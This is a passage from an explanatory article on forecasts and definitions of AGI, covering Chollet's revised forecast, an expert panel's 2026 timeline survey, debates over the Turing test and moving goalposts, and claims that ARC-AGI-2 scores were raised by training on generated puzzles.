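The conditions may also cause delay, because the Loebner contest stopped after 2019 and somebody would have to stage an equivalent, and because few laboratories have a reason to work on Montezuma's Revenge. The July 2026 figure predates Astra, so it does not reflect how forecasters responded to that model.

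### Chollet's revised forecast and an expert panel

Chollet responded to Astra by bringing forward his forecast for AGI, saying that progress had been twice as fast as he had foreseen, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when ARC-AGI-3 came out and the best models scored below 1%, he had already said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

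His change of mind carries some weight because he had long been sceptical of evidence based on skill alone. But it is still one person's judgement, and it relies heavily on a test he helped create.

Surveys of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026, before Astra, and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047. The median estimate of the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80%. Simply multiplying the figures gives the experts about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so an unconditional median would be later than 2050.

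Much of the difference between the panel's forecast and Metaculus's probably comes from their definitions. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Morris and colleagues' Expert level uses the same percentile but applies it to most tasks, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay the panel's date without affecting when a system reaches Expert level. A system could pass all four Metaculus tests and remain far below either standard. The respondents also differ, so the gap of over 20 years between the two medians can't be attributed to the definitions alone. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

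### Whether critics move the goalposts

Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost", because people revise the criteria whenever specialised systems meet them. The Turing test, for decades the best-known standard for machine intelligence, is a documented example. Morris and colleagues wrote that it is clearly insufficient as a test for AGI, since modern language models pass some versions of it. Taken by itself, this is just what enthusiasts complain about, because the test is being dropped on the grounds that machines succeeded at it.

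But Morris and colleagues also have an objection to the Turing test that does not depend on language models: it often shows how easy people are to fool. They cite Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 work on ELIZA, a simple program that kept up a conversation largely by turning users' statements into questions. Critics therefore knew of this weakness more than half a century before chatbots exploited it on a large scale.

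Defenders of the critics say that each landmark exposed a shortcut that nobody had properly allowed for. Chollet makes this argument about ARC-AGI-2, the second version of his puzzles. The forum users wjfox and funkervogt, in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, reproduce an article in which he estimates that OpenAI spent tens of millions of dollars on computing in 2025 to train models for it. He says OpenAI used the public puzzles to generate many more, to try to guess every possible task in advance, which he calls "preemptive brute forcing". Knoop says that top scores had reached 40–50% by December 2025.

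This is a benchmark creator's belief about another organisation's training, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. The attacks on KataGo are stronger evidence because they exposed its weakness in actual games.

A fair way to tell the two apart is to check what a critic said beforehand. Chollet named the result that would impress him and revised his forecast when it came. Gary Marcus is a more disputed case. In 2022 he proposed five tests for AGI, including understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. He also co-authored the ten-ability definition, which has fixed scoring. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but denied that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI. He expected it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world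 tasks. In these comments he did not ask for anything harder than he had in 2022.

Enthusiasts can also lower the standard for AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A high score on the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 does not show that a system meets this definition, so anyone who dates AGI to Astra because of that score is using an easier definition than OpenAI's own.

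Graded definitions make such shifts easier to notice, in either direction. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Morris and colleagues' levels with this advantage, because a critic who disputes one level must still say which one a system has reached. The paper also objects that no agreed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain linked to Google DeepMind, which develops some of the systems they would rate.
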